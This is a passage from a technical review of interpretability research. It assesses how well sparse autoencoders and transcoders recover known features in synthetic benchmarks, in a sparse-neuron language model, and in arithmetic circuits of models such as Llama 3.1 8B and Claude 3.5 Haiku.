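When the features' frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-$k$ SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them very common ones. Some of these misses are unsurprising, since the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 samples.

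This test is probably too crowded. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have 32 latents per dimension. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that crowding depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, more than twice the value in SynthSAEBench.

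Korznikov and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence from running the same four designs on SynthSAEBench:

| Design | Explained variance, $k=20$ | MMCS, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | MMCS, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

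The Matryoshka SAE with $k=20$ explains 77% of the variance, yet the true features have an average cosine similarity of only 0.309 with their closest latents. Explained variance ranks the four designs correctly at $k=20$, but its absolute value is misleading because 0.77 suggests a mostly correct dictionary.

Matryoshka SAEs score lowest in the table, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they matched the features best. The scores are not directly comparable. MMCS averages over all 16,384 features, so even a dictionary that matched 4,096 of them perfectly would score only about 0.35. The top-$k$ SAE could not have reached 0.825 with only 4,096 latents, so Korznikov and colleagues probably used wider SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training of their Matryoshka SAEs to revive latents that rarely fire. The best design for recovering features therefore seems to depend on the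 dictionary's width and on training details.

### Partly frozen dictionaries

Nobody can compute MMCS for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones they had handicapped. If a score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that cannot learn them properly should score much lower. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and handicapped some of them in one of three ways. One group kept its random initial decoder directions throughout training. A second group could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third group kept its random initial encoder weights, so training could adjust only the decoder and the activation threshold above which each latent fires.

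The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing some latents can, for example, make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while it still outputs French as the language spoken there.

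| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| random decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent from example texts and then predict from the description where the latent would fire. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization.

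The claim that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones is too strong. Across two models, two SAE designs and several versions of each handicap, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20.

The SAE with a restricted decoder is also less random than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its latents have practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any given feature. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. By comparison, in a space of Gemma's size, the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should fire. This SAE may therefore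 score well because it has partly learned the right features.

The random decoder is a cleaner test because its directions were drawn without reference to the model. It still loses only 0.05 in probing accuracy, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the decoder directions are right. The random encoder shows how much luck can contribute, since some of its tens of thousands of random latents will happen to correlate with almost any concept.

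### Which standard scores track true quality?

In his May 2026 audit, Chanin tested the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks, on dictionaries of known quality. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of three benchmarks. He then compared each benchmark's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by the matching score, using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

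Probing did reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.76 when the test used four latents to detect a single planted feature. With 16 latents, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify a poor dictionary but can't distinguish a good one from a very good one.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with classifiers for related categories, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether the others still work. At the standard setting, which removes ten latents, the TPP score's correlation with the matching score was −0.03.

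Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The correlation between SCR score and SAE quality was 0.65 with ten latents removed, but it fell to −0.64 with 500 removed, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the planted directions and activations. Even at the standard setting, this dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

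Both scores also behaved oddly on a real model. Chanin tracked SAEs during training on Gemma 2 2B and found that TPP and SCR with 500 latents removed fell over time, which would imply that the untrained SAE was better. He recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

Small differences between SAEs are hard to detect even with the more reliable scores. Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the versions from variation between training runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers usually improve SAEs through small changes of this kind, so one version can easily score best in a single benchmark run by chance.

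Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing scores, because the planted features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. These are the two scores on which Korznikov and colleagues' restricted decoder came closest to a fully trained one.

### Board games, grammars and compiled programs

Researchers had already tried to get lists of known features from trained networks whose tasks have a known structure. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. The models saw only lists of moves, but linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from their activations. This gives 768 candidate features for chess, one for each type of piece on each square, such as "there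 is a white knight on f3".

Karvonen and colleagues' coverage score takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each candidate feature and averages them. Their second score measures how well the board can be rebuilt from latents that are right at least 95% of the time. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces adds little to coverage, because it has poor recall for each piece, but it helps to rebuild the board. They acknowledge that both scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions. The probes also don't show whether the network represents the knight's position as a separate variable.

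Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, also tested whether the network used what the latents seemed to represent. They trained small transformers on three artificial grammars: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. In the arithmetic grammar, the network must track how many more expressions are needed to complete the sequence. One SAE latent fired exactly when one more was needed.

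If the network used this latent as its counter, forcing it to a high or low value should change how much the network writes. Menon and colleagues forced it to its highest value, zero and the negative of its highest value. The network still wrote the number of expressions needed every time, four more for one sequence and eight more for another. Changing a latent for adjectives in the English grammar had no visible effect on the sentences either. The network may keep several copies of such information, or the latent may correlate with the counter without being part of it. Under either explanation, someone who relied on the correlation would have misidentified the mechanism.

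The SAEs were also fragile. Menon and colleagues replaced the arithmetic model's activations with SAE reconstructions and counted how often the model still produced valid expressions. With top-$k$ SAEs, the average share of valid expressions ranged from 0% to 99.9%, depending on how they normalised the activations and the decoder.

Researchers know what a compiled network computes. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users also know where the transformer represents each variable. However, the compiler normally gives each variable its own dimensions, which leaves no superposition for a dictionary to resolve.

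### A language model with eight active neurons

The *Sparse Transformer* of October 2026 is an attempt to get known units in a network that has learned from natural language. It is a small language model with five layers, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The activations between its layers have 256 dimensions, but each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active keep their values on each token:

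$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}x)\big)$$

Each neuron has a key vector, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value vector, which it adds to the output when active. The output is therefore a sum of eight value vectors, and the experimenters know all of them.

The neurons are easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model predicted where the neuron fires with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. Accuracy was 67% for an ordinary network with as many neurons, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity.

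Small groups of neurons can also account for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping only 11 neurons in the whole network preserves 96% of that probability, while removing those 11 leaves 20% of it. For 15 of 16 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95%, with a median of 12. Some of these groups are only part of the mechanism. Three neurons were enough to produce "mirror", but removing them left 90% of its probability, so other neurons can also produce it.

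The experimenters then trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer's MLP and a transcoder on the same MLP, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. They scored both with MMCS:

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| normalised error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| MMCS with the true value vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| MMCS with the true key vectors | not applicable | 0.564 |

Random directions would give an MMCS of about 0.24. The transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active latents, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, each with three random starts. The SAE's score for the value vectors was at most 0.47.

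Neither result is close to full recovery. The transcoder has the same form as the MLP, so it could have copied every neuron and reached zero error. Its error is only 1%, but its input directions have an average similarity of 0.56 with the true ones. Its output directions average 0.709, which is about what a dictionary made entirely of pairs would score, although we can't tell from an average whether the latents are pairs.

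*Sparse Transformer* attributes the transcoder's advantage to its objective. An SAE can reconstruct the output from convenient but wrong directions, while a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. On this view, the transcoder did better because it never sees the output it has to predict, even though its task is harder.

The transcoder has the easier task in one respect, though. The MLP selects its neurons by multiplying the input by a matrix and keeping the eight largest results, and the transcoder's encoder can do the same. The SAE has to infer which eight value vectors were active from their sum. Suppose the value vectors point in random directions and the SAE scores each one by its dot product with the output. If all eight neurons are active at strength 1, their scores are around 1, while the highest score among the inactive neurons is around 0.7. A neuron active at half strength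 would often score lower than an inactive one. O'Neill and colleagues analysed this limit of one-layer encoders, and it could account for part of the gap. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a search would distinguish the two explanations.

### Do the neurons deserve to be called ground truth?

*Sparse Transformer* calls its neurons an "operational ground truth" because the MLP's output is a sparse sum of their value vectors and because they are interpretable. The first reason is certainly true, but it isn't enough by itself. Any MLP's output is a sum of its neurons' value vectors, and nobody treats an ordinary language model's neurons as its features for that reason. These neurons differ in that so few are active and each seems to stand for one thing.

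The evidence that each neuron stands for one thing is thinner: a prediction score for 100 neurons and an inspection of 20 by hand. A high prediction score can't rule out compound features, which can be just as easy to describe. Korznikov, whose restricted SAEs scored about as high on a similar measure, is also first author on *Sparse Transformer*.

Some of the 20 neurons look like combinations. One fires on "listen" only after a negation, as in "did not listen". Another fires on "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing", and a third on "in" when a character notices something in the surroundings. A network with separate features for negation and listening could represent "did not listen" with both. But only eight of this network's 8,192 neurons are active at a time, which creates an incentive to merge common combinations, as in a sparse dictionary.

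Whether this matters depends on what the test is for. If the network really has one neuron for "did not listen", a transcoder that splits it into two latents misdescribes the layer, so the neurons are the right ground truth for testing mechanistic faithfulness. They are a poor ground truth for testing whether dictionaries find reusable concepts, because a dictionary that merges the same combinations as the network would score well, while a compositional dictionary would score lower for separating them.

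The known neurons are also not evidence of how an ordinary network stores its features. Each neuron in this model represents one feature by design, so a method that only copied neurons would get a perfect score.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that nearly copy single neurons in transcoders for ordinary language models other than Gemma 3 4B. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these latents form a distinct cluster, typically with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 to a single neuron's directions. The latents also tend to fire when the neuron they copy is strongly active.

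They fire more than ten times as often as other latents. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they make up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all activations. They are much rarer in early layers.

Other latents depend more on the random start of training. When two transcoders with 32,000 latents differed only in that start, about 9,800 latents had a close match in the other transcoder, and 78% of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, roughly the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations count separately. Fewer than half of these were copies, so very wide transcoders find some stable latents that are not copies of neurons. In the top-$k$ transcoders, many of the remaining latents had barely moved from their random starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents still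 in use had moved, so how far latents move depends on the training method.

The other latents may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. In 76% of cases, the most relevant transcoder latent fired most strongly on the phrase itself, which almost never happened for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings become active, and the transcoder has latents that combine a few neurons into a clean "red" feature. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations but harder to interpret at lower ones. It is still uncertain whether the model itself uses the cleaner features.

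Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in MLPs and then applied a learned linear correction. This reconstructed the MLPs' output less accurately than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what transcoders capture therefore improves reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

These findings make the transcoder's win in the Sparse Transformer harder to interpret. Copying neurons would earn a high score there because it is the right answer in that model. In an ordinary model, it may mean that the transcoder has left superposition unresolved, which would defeat the purpose of the dictionary.

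*Sparse Transformer* provides the material for a better test. It trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192, with an error of about 8%. Each sparse neuron was spread mainly over about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron responded to words as unrelated as "own", "they", "together" and "upon". Both sets of directions are known, so one could train a transcoder on the smaller MLP and check whether it copies the 1,024 mixed neurons or recovers the 8,192 sparse ones behind them. The paper does not report this test.

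## Do the findings hold for arithmetic in language models?

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, alongside everything else. Researchers have found circles and Fourier features in these models that resemble those in small networks trained on modular addition. They have also applied sparse dictionaries to language models doing sums, so arithmetic is a good test of whether the earlier findings carry over.

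### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. They converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers and split those scores into waves. A few waves stood out, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 raises the scores of all even or all odd numbers, and a wave with period 10 favours numbers that end in a particular digit.

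For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to pick out 108. The long waves raised the scores of numbers near 108, and the short ones distinguished between those numbers. The long waves came mostly from the MLPs, and the short ones mostly from the attention layers.

These waves depended on pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on sums, it used only long waves and was less accurate. It reached perfect test accuracy once they gave it the token embeddings of a pretrained model, which already contain waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit numbers written in base ten, whereas the key frequencies in modular addition vary with the random seed.

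In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described how three mid-sized language models represent a number $n$ as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line:

$$h(n) \approx c\,n + \sum_T \Big(u_T \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} + v_T \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big)$$

Here $c$, $u_T$ and $v_T$ are fixed vectors and $T$ runs over a few periods. Their interventions showed that the helix matters for addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add with a form of the Clock, combining the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$.

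### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for circles in language model activations. They expected the sparsity penalty to divide each circle among many latents, so they grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the shapes. They found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 Small, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

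Engels and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions that require adding days or months. Intervening on the circles affected the answers, and they concluded that the circles are the basic units of computation in these tasks. This suggests that the models use a Clock with seven or twelve positions, much like the networks that add modulo 59 or 113.

### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, proposed a different account, in which many simple rules each slightly raise the score of the right answer. They studied four language models and found that, in the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each of the four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it contributes to the answer for 226 − 68, which is 158. Other neurons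 respond to properties such as the first number being even.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to types of rule like these. When they deleted all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They accept that models have Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

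Their evidence does not clearly separate the two accounts. A wave with period 2 would also appear in a single neuron as the rule "the first number is even". They chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its strongest activations overlapped enough with it. A neuron that carries part of a wave could pass that test. The accounts differ mainly on whether the rules are unrelated or fit together as parts of one computation.

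### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the circles and the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. For example, copying "October" into the computation for "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

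Before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of months worked over 95% of the time. After that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the result worked almost every time. So the model combines the inputs at this layer, at the last word of the prompt. If it did so by moving around a circle of twelve months, a circle for the answer should be present there, but probes could not reliably find one at that word until layers 22 to 25.

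The model uses ordinary addition instead. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14, though sometimes 114. Results of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both mean September. For questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied result was still the correct sum in 63% of interventions, which means the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June.

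This changes the interpretation of the circles but is consistent with the results of Engels and colleagues' interventions. The model still reads "August" from a circle of months, so moving a month around that circle would change the answer regardless of how the model adds.

Feucht and colleagues then found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, do most of this computation. Deleting them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the plane of its own period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to a vector that points to 2, the final digit of 22.

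In this layer, the neurons that look like separate rules together carry out a Fourier computation. This is the best evidence so far for choosing between the accounts, but it covers only one layer and sums no larger than 200. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 would match a wave with period 100 only if it also fired between 250 and 280, which sums this small can't test. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, and neurons that respond to a single narrow range may still matter there. Feucht and colleagues also had to strengthen the Fourier features tenfold to steer the model's answers, so other parts of the model probably contribute.

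The result may not apply to other models either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar periodic features for numbers can differ in how those features function. In models that learn addition from scratch, whether Fourier features appear depends on how the tokenizer divides numbers. If each number is a single token, it also depends on the optimiser.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

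Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, which show which latents are active on one prompt and how strongly each contributes to later ones. To see what a latent responds to in arithmetic, they measured its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

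The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

1. On the rough path, a latent for adding something near 57 contributes to a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That latent contributes to one for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, a latent for a number ending in 9 contributes to one for adding such a number. This leads to a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which contributes to a latent for a sum ending in 5.

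The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that long and short waves have the same two roles, but the latents here represent ranges and digits instead of sines and cosines.

The latent for 6 and 9 is like one entry in a table of single-digit sums, and Anthropic's researchers call such latents lookup-table features. The same latent also fired in a different context, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to compute the year of publication, 1995. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so the final digits are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

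Asking the model how it added does not help check the graph. Claude's answer was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it does not match the two paths.

### A stored table or a divided circle?

Claude may really store a table of digit sums. The table has only 100 entries, far fewer than the number of facts a language model stores, and every entry is useful in a huge number of texts. The latent for 6 and 9 works in both sums and citations, as one would expect if the model reuses a stored fact.

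But a sparse dictionary could produce the same latents from a model that adds with waves. Suppose the model places each final digit on circles with periods 10 and 5 and on a line for odd and even, all with radius 1, and keeps the two digits in separate directions. Three dictionaries can then reconstruct the activations exactly:

| Each latent stands for | Latents | Active at once | Mean L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
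| plus or minus a sine or cosine | 20 | about 9 | 7.1 |
| a digit in one position | 20 | 2 | 3.5 |
| a pair of digits | 100 | 1 | 2.4 |

A one-layer encoder can pick out each pair because a pair's vector has a dot product of 6 with itself and at most 3.5 with any other pair's vector. The L1 penalty therefore favours the table, as it favoured one latent per pair in modular addition when the inputs were side by side.

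Another reason a transcoder would learn pairs is that, in the layer that first combines the digits, it cannot have a latent that fires on every pair whose sum ends in 5 and on no others, just as it could not have a latent for a single sum in modular addition. It needs an intermediate step, and the sparsest is a latent for each pair, because only one has to be active. A later layer can then have latents for the sum's final digit. The graph for 36 + 59 has this order, so a transcoder could produce such a graph whether or not the model has a table.

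SAEs do divide curved shapes like this in language models. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represent years. Most of the SAEs had some latents that fire on years ending in a particular digit and others that carry information about the decade. These resemble the exact and rough paths in Claude's graph, and Feucht and colleagues found that the same Llama model adds using waves. The comparison is indirect because Bhalla and colleagues applied the SAEs to years in text instead of sums.

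One earlier result seemed to limit this explanation. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs stop dividing a circle into arcs when the points lie at varying distances from its centre. The distances vary in GPT-2's circles of days, too. But in Engels and colleagues' reconstructions, another direction measures the intensity of the feature and grows with the distance, so the points lie roughly on a cone. This makes it possible to divide the circle again. If $r$ is the distance from the centre and $u$ points at one of the seven days, the latent

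$$\mathrm{ReLU}(5\,u\cdot x - 4r)$$

fires on that day and no other, whatever the distance, because both terms grow with $r$. An encoder can compute it because the intensity direction supplies $r$.

Researchers may be able to recover a shape that is split across several latents by grouping those latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate the latents for days, colours and temperatures in Llama. Grouping them by which ones tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. Even then, most shapes needed many more latents than they had dimensions, and some latents belonged to several groups.

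### Which intervention would separate the two readings?

The swap that changed 1995 to 1998 is consistent with both a table and circles, so it does not show which the model uses. If the model has a table, the swap selects another entry. If it uses circles, the latent for 9 and 9 writes the position of the digit 8, so adding it moves the result to 8.

A better test would nudge the model's own activations, without using the dictionary, and measure how the layer's output responds. On the period-10 circle, the final digit of the sum lies at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ is 36 degrees times the sum. If the layer adds angles, a small increase in the first digit's angle moves the output in the direction

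$$(-\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

which is at right angles to the output itself. If the layer has a single active table entry for 6 and 9, the nudge can change only how active that entry is. The output then becomes longer or shorter but keeps pointing at 5. An experimenter could also move the first digit halfway from 6 to 7. With angles, the output should lie on the circle halfway between 5 and 6. With sharp table entries, it should jump from one to the other or shrink in between.

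Overlapping table entries would complicate this, because a mixture of several entries can rotate smoothly as their activations change. In the small networks that Yip and colleagues studied, many neurons with overlapping responses performed the rotation together. Deleting parts of the model would help distinguish a table from waves. If the model has a table, deleting whatever represents 6 + 9 should break that sum and leave 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 alone. If it uses waves, deleting one part should cause regular errors across all pairs of digits.

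Feucht and colleagues have done something close to this in Llama. Two of the 28 neurons have period 2, and deleting only these moved probability from the right answers to neighbouring answers, which have the opposite parity. The number of neurons is also evidence against a table. A table of final digits with one neuron per entry would need 100 neurons, or 55 if the order of the digits does not matter, but this layer works fairly well with 28.

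Single neurons can still look like entries in an addition table. For questions about hours, one period-5 neuron multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Alone, the neuron resembles the entry for 0 + 1 modulo 5, but the model gets the answer by adding its output to those of the other period-5 neurons.

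So for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary with a latent for each pair of digits would probably be dividing up a more continuous computation. We don't know whether this is also true of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement for the model's MLPs may use different mechanisms from the model. They tested their graphs by changing latents and found mostly consistent effects, but such effects could occur whether the model handles digit pairs separately or uses a more continuous computation.

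### Years after 1711

The greater-than task allows a direct comparison of a CLT with an earlier account of a language model's mechanism. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two digits that make a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found neurons in its MLPs that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 latents on GPT-2 Small and compared its latents with those neurons.

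Some of the most influential latents ignored the starting year. One favoured ending years above 12, and especially above 60, so it promoted 62 even when the war started in 90. Others were very narrow:

| Starting years on which the latent has an effect | Ending years it favours |
|---|---|
| 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | around 11 |
| below 27 | low years, including ones that are too early |

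Other latents had no obvious role in the comparison. For example, one promotes even years after an odd starting year, and another promotes multiples of five.

Goodfire concludes that the CLT found relevant, interpretable latents, but that they give a less clean picture than the neurons do and sometimes look like special-case lookups. This is expected from the work on toy models. The task has about 100 starting years and the CLT has 49,152 latents in each layer, which is more than enough for it to have latents that cover only a few years each.

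The evidence is limited because the researchers selected the latents using only the prompt about 1711. This explains why all of them are active near 11. It does not fully explain why some have no effect elsewhere, because a latent for the general comparison would also be active near 11. Combining results from many prompts might still have produced a cleaner set. The latent that affects only starting year 11 also fires before a wider range of numbers in ordinary text. The measure is taken for each latent in isolation, and Goodfire could not explain the discrepancy.

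### From 12,769 sums to ordinary text

Modular addition with a modulus of 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, few enough for a dictionary to have a latent for each. There are even fewer final digits and starting years. Most of language has far more combinations. For example, 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns make 10 million pairs, and adding a second adjective gives about 10 billion combinations. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents to cover everything the model does.

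A combination therefore has to occur often enough to justify its own latent. Merging two features lowers L1 only when they occur together, so if one pair occurs a thousand times as often as another, a latent for it reduces total L1 a thousand times as much. A dictionary might then have a latent for "red wine" but represent "yellow shovel" with separate latents for the colour and the object. A larger dictionary could include latents for rarer combinations.

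Compound features therefore probably make up a smaller share of a language model's dictionary than of a dictionary trained on a toy model with few inputs. The toy-model results should transfer best to small sets whose combinations are all common, such as digits, dates and times. They should also transfer to fixed phrases and passages that appear many times in the dictionary's training data.

The data also limit what the network itself can learn. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, sometimes with variables in place of numbers, as in "c = 53, c + 3". After 30,000 training steps, the networks could add unseen pairs of numbers only if training had included at least about a quarter of the 3,481 possible pairs. In the network they examined, one MLP did the addition whether the inputs were numbers or variables, much as one MLP in Llama adds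 both numbers and months. When Exoo and colleagues ran this part of the network separately, it added 99.94% of pairs correctly.

A language model sees a far smaller share of possible word combinations. It may still learn reusable parts, because words have much more in common than their pairings, but it may not do so for every combination. So it is harder than in modular addition to tell whether a latent for one combination is a mistake.

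Superposition could make sines and cosines either easier or harder to recover from a language model than from the small addition networks. Those networks have hundreds of neurons for a few dozen variables, nearly all of which are active on every input. In a language model, the sine and cosine of a number are needed only when the text involves numbers, so they are sparse across all text, and a dictionary could give them a few latents that stay off elsewhere. But whenever a number does appear, several sines and cosines are active together, so latents for particular digits still have a lower L1. The language model also stores many unrelated features in the same dimensions, which adds interference that the small networks mostly avoid.

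A language model also runs several procedures at once. Claude's graph shows it combining a rough estimate with an exact final digit. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation are not important for the other three. A dictionary could be right about one procedure and wrong about another in the same sum. For example, if the model used a table for final digits and a continuous computation for size, showing that a lookup latent is correct on the first path would not show that the latents for ranges are correct on the second.

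Prior knowledge may be the hardest condition to meet outside arithmetic, because for most things a language model does, nobody has as clear an idea of what to look for. Feucht and colleagues looked for sines and cosines because earlier work had found them in small networks and language models. They tested every period from 1 to 150, and the ones that fit base ten stood out. Someone who had only the latents from an attribution graph would see digits and ranges, and would have little reason to look for circles behind them.

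Llama's 28 neurons now give researchers a partly known solution against which to check dictionaries in a language model. Researchers could train transcoders of several sizes on the layer-18 MLP, using ordinary text, and examine the latents that fire during sums. If latents for pairs of digits appeared, and larger dictionaries had more of them while the 28 neurons stayed the same, the table of digit pairs would be a product of the dictionary.
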